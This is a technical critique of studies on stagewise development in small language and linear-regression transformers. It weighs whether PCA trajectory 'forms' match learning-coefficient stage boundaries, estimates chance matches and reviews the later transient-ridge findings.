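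### Six forms and eight boundaries

| Model | Form | Nearest boundary | Distance | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500 | 500 after | 6,500–10,000 |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,000 | 700 after | 17,500–25,000 |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 after | 1,800–2,600 |
| Regression | 34,500 | 40,000 | 5,500 before | 30,000–40,000 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 126,000 | 19,900 before | 90,000–125,000 |
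| Regression | 168,900 | 126,000 | 42,900 after | 150,000–190,000 |

Three boundaries have no form near them: steps 900 and 8,500 in the language model and step 320,000 in the regression transformer.

Some forms come before their boundary and others after it. Smoothing could explain some of this, but the presumed filter width of 6,000 steps is much smaller than a gap of 19,900 steps.

The distances also depend on the time scale. Ratios are arguably fairer than differences, because the coefficient's boundaries come from its slope against the logarithm of training time. By ratio, the regression form at step 2,500 is the worst match, at 2.5 times the step of its boundary. The forms at steps 34,500 and 106,100 differ from their boundaries by factors of 1.16 and 1.19, and the last form differs by a factor of 1.34.

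Forms are also no more common near the clearest boundaries. Four of the eight boundaries don't depend on a tolerance: steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression run. Two of these four have a form nearby, compared with three of the four that do depend on a tolerance.

Several ranges of influence begin or end almost exactly at a boundary, as at 6,500, 40,000 and 126,000. But Hoogland and colleagues give no rule for where a range should start and stop, so the boundaries may have influenced their choice of ranges.

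### The form in the middle of a stage

Hoogland and colleagues match every regression form to a boundary except the last, at step 168,900, which they suggest indicates a substage. Relaxing the coefficient's tolerance adds candidate boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. The boundary at 220,000 would split the long fourth stage in two, with the unmatched form in the first part.

However, the form is further from the new boundary at step 220,000, which is 51,100 steps away, than from the old one at step 126,000. It lies near the middle of the proposed substage, whose midpoint is step 173,000. The other forms count as evidence because they lie near the edge of a stage, but this one counts only because it lies inside a stage. Every step lies inside some stage, so a form at any step would meet that standard.

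In the summary of the substages, no measured change in behaviour or structure begins or ends at step 168,900, which counts against treating it as a new boundary. The model continues to specialise in typical inputs, and the weights of more of its layers shrink towards zero, as they do throughout the substage.

### Matches expected by chance

The chance of two random matches depends on which part of the run was searched (own derivation). About 11 per cent of the language run lies within 700 steps of a boundary, so two forms placed at random would both land that close 1.3 per cent of the time. But Hoogland and colleagues say they did not analyse forms in the final stage, which takes up two-thirds of the run, although their second form lies just inside it. If the search covered only the first 17,700 steps, 32 per cent of that range lies within 700 steps of a boundary, and the chance of two matches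 rises to 10 per cent.

In the regression run, the search extended to step 320,000. Counting the form at step 106,100 as a match requires a tolerance of about 20,000 steps, and at that tolerance 37.5 per cent of the search period would count as a match. Four steps chosen at random would then produce at least three matches with a probability of about 15 per cent. These figures are rough, but a better guide than the count of five out of six.

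Once the researcher has chosen the settings, a program finds the coefficient's boundaries without further judgement. Finding the forms comes second and involves inspecting circles and evolutes in plots, so whoever did this could already have known where the boundaries were.

A form that appears near the same stage boundary in every training run is very unlikely to be an accident of one plot. Hoogland and colleagues trained the regression model from five random seeds and found that the stages came in the same order each time, though their timing varied slightly. However, they tabulate forms for only one of those seeds, and they trained the language model from only one, so the table of forms comes from two training runs.

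The researchers compared their score curves with those of a simulated random walk in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the curves resembled the walk's waves only during certain stages. The observation is useful, but they made it by eye, and it doesn't show how often a random walk would produce forms near stage boundaries.

### What changed in the models near these dates

The best evidence for the language model's stages comes from its behaviour, and it doesn't favour the boundaries that have forms.

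At step 900, the model's predictions come closest to the bigram statistics of the text, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 nats (a unit of information) above the lowest possible value. The model also begins to use its positional embedding, the learned numbers that encode where each token stands in the sequence. Setting these to zero has no effect on the test loss before step 900 but increasingly raises it afterwards. This boundary is one of the best supported in the study, but no form in the projected trajectory marks it.

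During the second stage, the model improves at common sequences of three and four tokens. To check that it isn't just getting better at using context, Hoogland and colleagues compared its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with its loss on ordinary text at the same position. The ratio of the ordinary-text loss to the common-sequence loss rises to several times its starting value.

The induction mechanism then develops in two stages. From step 6,500, certain first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token. From step 8,500, two second-layer heads turn into induction heads, and in-context learning improves, as measured by the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 100,000 texts. The form at step 7,000 falls early in the first stage, and the form at step 17,700 comes just after the second ends. There is no form at step 8,500, when the second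 stage begins.

These dates are a problem for one of the study's claims. Hoogland and colleagues identify a vertex of their first form with the pivot that Olsson and colleagues saw in 2022. That pivot coincided with the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning, but in the 2024 model both begin about 1,500 steps after the first form. Either the two bends are different events, or the bend can come before the change it was supposed to mark. The two studies differ in data, model size and what they recorded, so the published dates aren't enough to tell which.

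Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which could have served as a control because it can't develop induction heads. It too comes closest to bigram statistics at step 900. They report its loss, learning coefficient and several behavioural measures, but not its trajectory. If that trajectory also had a form near step 17,700, induction heads could not be the cause.

For the regression transformer, the behavioural changes are spread over long periods:

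- By about step 1,000, the model has learned to predict values close to zero, the best guess without using the examples.
- From 1,000 to 40,000, it learns to use the examples. Around step 23,000, it stops improving its predictions from the later examples, though the earlier ones keep getting more useful.
- From about 75,000 to 130,000, it gets worse on inputs much larger than those it usually sees in training, while performance on ordinary inputs continues to improve.

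The forms at steps 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100 fall during these changes, but the changes last so long that most other steps would too. The curvature of the loss landscape plateaus at different times, near steps 20,000 and 120,000, and only the second plateau is close to a main boundary.

### Turning a form back into outputs

Hoogland and colleagues tried to find out what a model at a form's point Q would predict. For the first language form, Q has coordinates 99, −5 and 14, so the corresponding vector is

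f = 99u₁ − 5u₂ + 14u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the principal directions. This vector has 10,000 entries, one for each token in the fixed sample. They subtracted the average entry, divided by the standard deviation and looked at the most extreme values.

Most of the largest positive entries belong to tokens at the end of a word, where the next token starts with a space. Many of the largest negative ones belong to tokens inside a word such as "plaintiff" or "welcome", where the next token continues the word. So f favours ending the current word and starting a new one, which the researchers informally summarise as a heuristic that words should be short. Both lists contain exceptions, and the researchers acknowledge that sorting tokens by whether a space follows is coarse.

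However, little in this reading is specific to step 7,000 (own derivation). The length of f is √(99² + 5² + 14²) ≈ 100.1, so its cosine with u₁ is 99/100.1 ≈ 0.99, and the form is nearly parallel to the first principal direction. Hoogland and colleagues also noticed the resemblance. Word endings therefore describe the broadest change in training, and any point far out along that axis would get the same reading.

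Between the two forms, the model's own score on u₁ falls from 109 at step 7,000 to −31 at step 17,700, so the model moves away from the word-ending pattern. One possible explanation is that it was getting better at completing words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, which is common with a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Tracking the logits of the two groups of tokens separately could test this guess.

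The second form is more distinctive. Its coordinates are −21, 33 and 30, which give cosines of −0.43, 0.67 and 0.61 with the three directions (own derivation), so no single component dominates.

Many of its extreme entries belong to tokens in repeated patterns, the kind that induction heads copy. In one example, a text about space missions mentions Europa again, repeating a pair of tokens from 56 positions earlier. Such repeats are more common among entries over 1.5 standard deviations above the average than in the sample as a whole. Entries equally far below the average also include repeats, but odd ones. The first five all repeat a placeholder for unreadable characters.

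The positive entries are consistent with the induction heads that formed in the preceding stage. But once these heads exist, the model's outputs on repeated text will also be unusual at many later steps. Showing that the form adds information would require lifting other points in the same way, such as the trajectory's positions at steps 12,000 and 30,000, and finding fewer repeats among their extreme entries. The study does compare the form with the model at step 17,700 and with the second principal direction, and its measures distinguish the form from that direction.

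The regression forms have no such interpretation. The column for their content in the published table is empty.

### What the retitled version keeps

The paper's title has changed more than once. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the 2024 version by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, ends the stages at the same steps as before, but its tables of stages no longer have a row for forms. The stated method doesn't include essential dynamics in either this version or the 2025 one.

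Hoogland and colleagues give no reason for this change in the introduction or the discussion of related work. They cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction, but don't mention forms in doing so. So the change isn't a retraction of the 2024 findings on forms. It does show that the case for the stages doesn't depend on forms, which had only been supporting evidence.

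The retitled version also reports similar stage divisions with other training seeds. This strengthens the case for the stages, and would make it easier to properly test forms as stage markers, since each additional run has its own boundaries to compare them with.

### Many models in one plane

A year after the first version, Carroll and colleagues used trajectories to study regression transformers trained on a limited number of different tasks. They call this number, M, the task diversity. A transformer could memorise those tasks or learn a general method that also works on new ones. Both solutions have exact formulas, so one can calculate the outputs of a model using either and see how close the trajectory comes to them.

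The general solution is ridge regression. If the earlier examples form a matrix X of inputs and a vector Y of targets, it estimates the task as

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and predicts t̂·x for the next input x. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

The memorising solution, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), averages the M known tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the examples better. The weight of task m is proportional to

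exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. As M grows, its predictions approach those of ridge regression, so the advantage of memorising shrinks. On a new task, memorising can produce large errors because the correct task isn't among the M memorised ones.

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers, each with about 2.65 million parameters and the same initial weights. Task diversity (M) ranged from 1 to 32,768, except that one model received a new task for every sequence, making M effectively infinite. The task sets were nested, so every model's training data included the first task.

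The fixed inputs were 512 sequences from this shared task. Each output vector contains a model's 16 predictions for every sequence, 8,192 numbers in total, all of which the loss function scores. Each model has 2,203 checkpoints. The team ran one PCA on all 52,872 output vectors, then projected ridge regression and the dMMSE solution for each M into the same plane. They left these ideal solutions out of the PCA, so the solutions did not affect the axes.

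### A detour through ridge regression

The models took different routes depending on the number of tasks, M. With very few tasks, they went directly towards dMMSE. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards ridge regression, then turned and ended near dMMSE, a detour that Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. The models with 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two solutions. With 362 tasks or more, the models went towards ridge regression and stayed there.

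The team dated the turn separately by testing every checkpoint on 512 sequences with new tasks. A model that uses ridge regression does well on these sequences, while one that has memorised its training tasks does not. In the intermediate models, the loss on these sequences falls and then rises, and its minimum marks when the model starts to get worse at new tasks.

| Task diversity M | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
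|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | near dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | near dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | near dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | near dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | near ridge |
| Infinite | 150,000 (last step) | near ridge |

PCA can't have created the match between this minimum and the turn in the second PC score by fitting the test data, because the two measurements use different inputs, one from the shared task and the other from new tasks. However, the match is shown only in plots, since the published table gives the times of the loss minima but not of the turns.

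The shift in timing is stronger evidence than any single match. Every run has the same length and checkpoint schedule, so an artifact of either should appear at about the same step in all of them, but the turn comes more than ten times later with 256 tasks than with 16. All these detours occur in the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate is rising, but its schedule is the same for every M and so can't explain the differences between models.

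Joint PCA also avoids one artifact of single-run PCA, where a steadily rising first score forces the second to turn. In a joint analysis, the scores must sum to zero and be uncorrelated only across all the runs combined (own derivation). If one model moves through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and another through (0, 0), (1, −1) and (2, −2), the principal directions of the combined data are the coordinate axes, and neither score turns in either run. When some runs turn and others don't, as happened here, the difference has to be explained by the models or their data.

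Carroll and colleagues also identified which outputs produce the turn. The second component depends most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence. At those positions, the model has seen only two to four examples of a task with eight unknown components, so its predictions depend heavily on the prior over tasks. Memorising and ridge regression therefore give very different predictions at these positions, and their predictions become more alike as examples accumulate.

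The plane captures only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so a trajectory could come close to ridge regression in the plot but remain far from it in other directions. The team therefore also measured distances to ridge regression and dMMSE in the space of all 8,192 outputs. They used these distances to judge which models approximated ridge regression when the loss was lowest, and which approximated dMMSE at the end of training.

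PCA on the logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone gave similar curves to the full set, but PCA on the evenly spaced checkpoints alone gave noticeably different ones. Increasing the number of input sequences beyond 16 made little difference. Three smaller architectures also took the detour, and the value of M at which models stop returning to dMMSE rose slightly with model size. All of these results come from one training seed, so they don't show how much the turns vary between otherwise identical runs. Carroll and colleagues point out that joint PCA could also compare such runs.

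Their result concerns the turning point of one score, not cusps or vertices in every plot, so it doesn't confirm the 2024 forms. The model with infinite M trains on the same kind of data as the 2024 regression transformer, but its trajectory moves directly toward ridge regression in the joint plane, without the reversal that the earlier study found in its first two components. This isn't a failed replication, because the models differ in size, training length and recorded outputs, but it does mean that a sharp turn in one analysis of regression training need not appear in another.

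### Does the learning coefficient show the same turn?

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, a simple solution with a higher loss can be more probable than a complex one with a lower loss, but only while data are scarce. If the loss gap is g and the gap in the learning coefficient is c, then the simple solution wins, to leading order, as long as

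gn < c ln n,

where n is the number of samples. With c = 50 and g = 0.01, the preference changes at about n = 54,500 (own derivation). Halving the loss gap moves the change to about 117,000. As M grows, memorising offers a smaller reduction in loss and probably requires a more complex model, so the turn should come later, as it did.

However, training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and training steps aren't samples. The formula also predicts that every model with finite M will eventually move away from ridge regression, but the models trained on 362 or more tasks never did. The team doesn't know whether these models lacked capacity, needed more training or had become less able to change.

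The coefficient only partly supports the explanation. Among fully trained models that memorise, it rises with M at first and passes the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detours begin, as the explanation requires. Above M = 32, however, it unexpectedly levels off. During training, it spikes near the turn for some of the smaller intermediate values of M, but for the larger ones the spike is weak or absent. Carroll and colleagues suspect that other changes inside those models hide the spike, because the turn comes close to the time when the coefficient falls in every run.

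The 2024 study used the coefficient alone to decide what counted as a boundary. In some of these later models, the loss on new tasks and the second PC score both show a clear change from one solution towards another, but the coefficient does not. The 2024 procedure might have counted a real turn as a miss if it had been used to date those runs.
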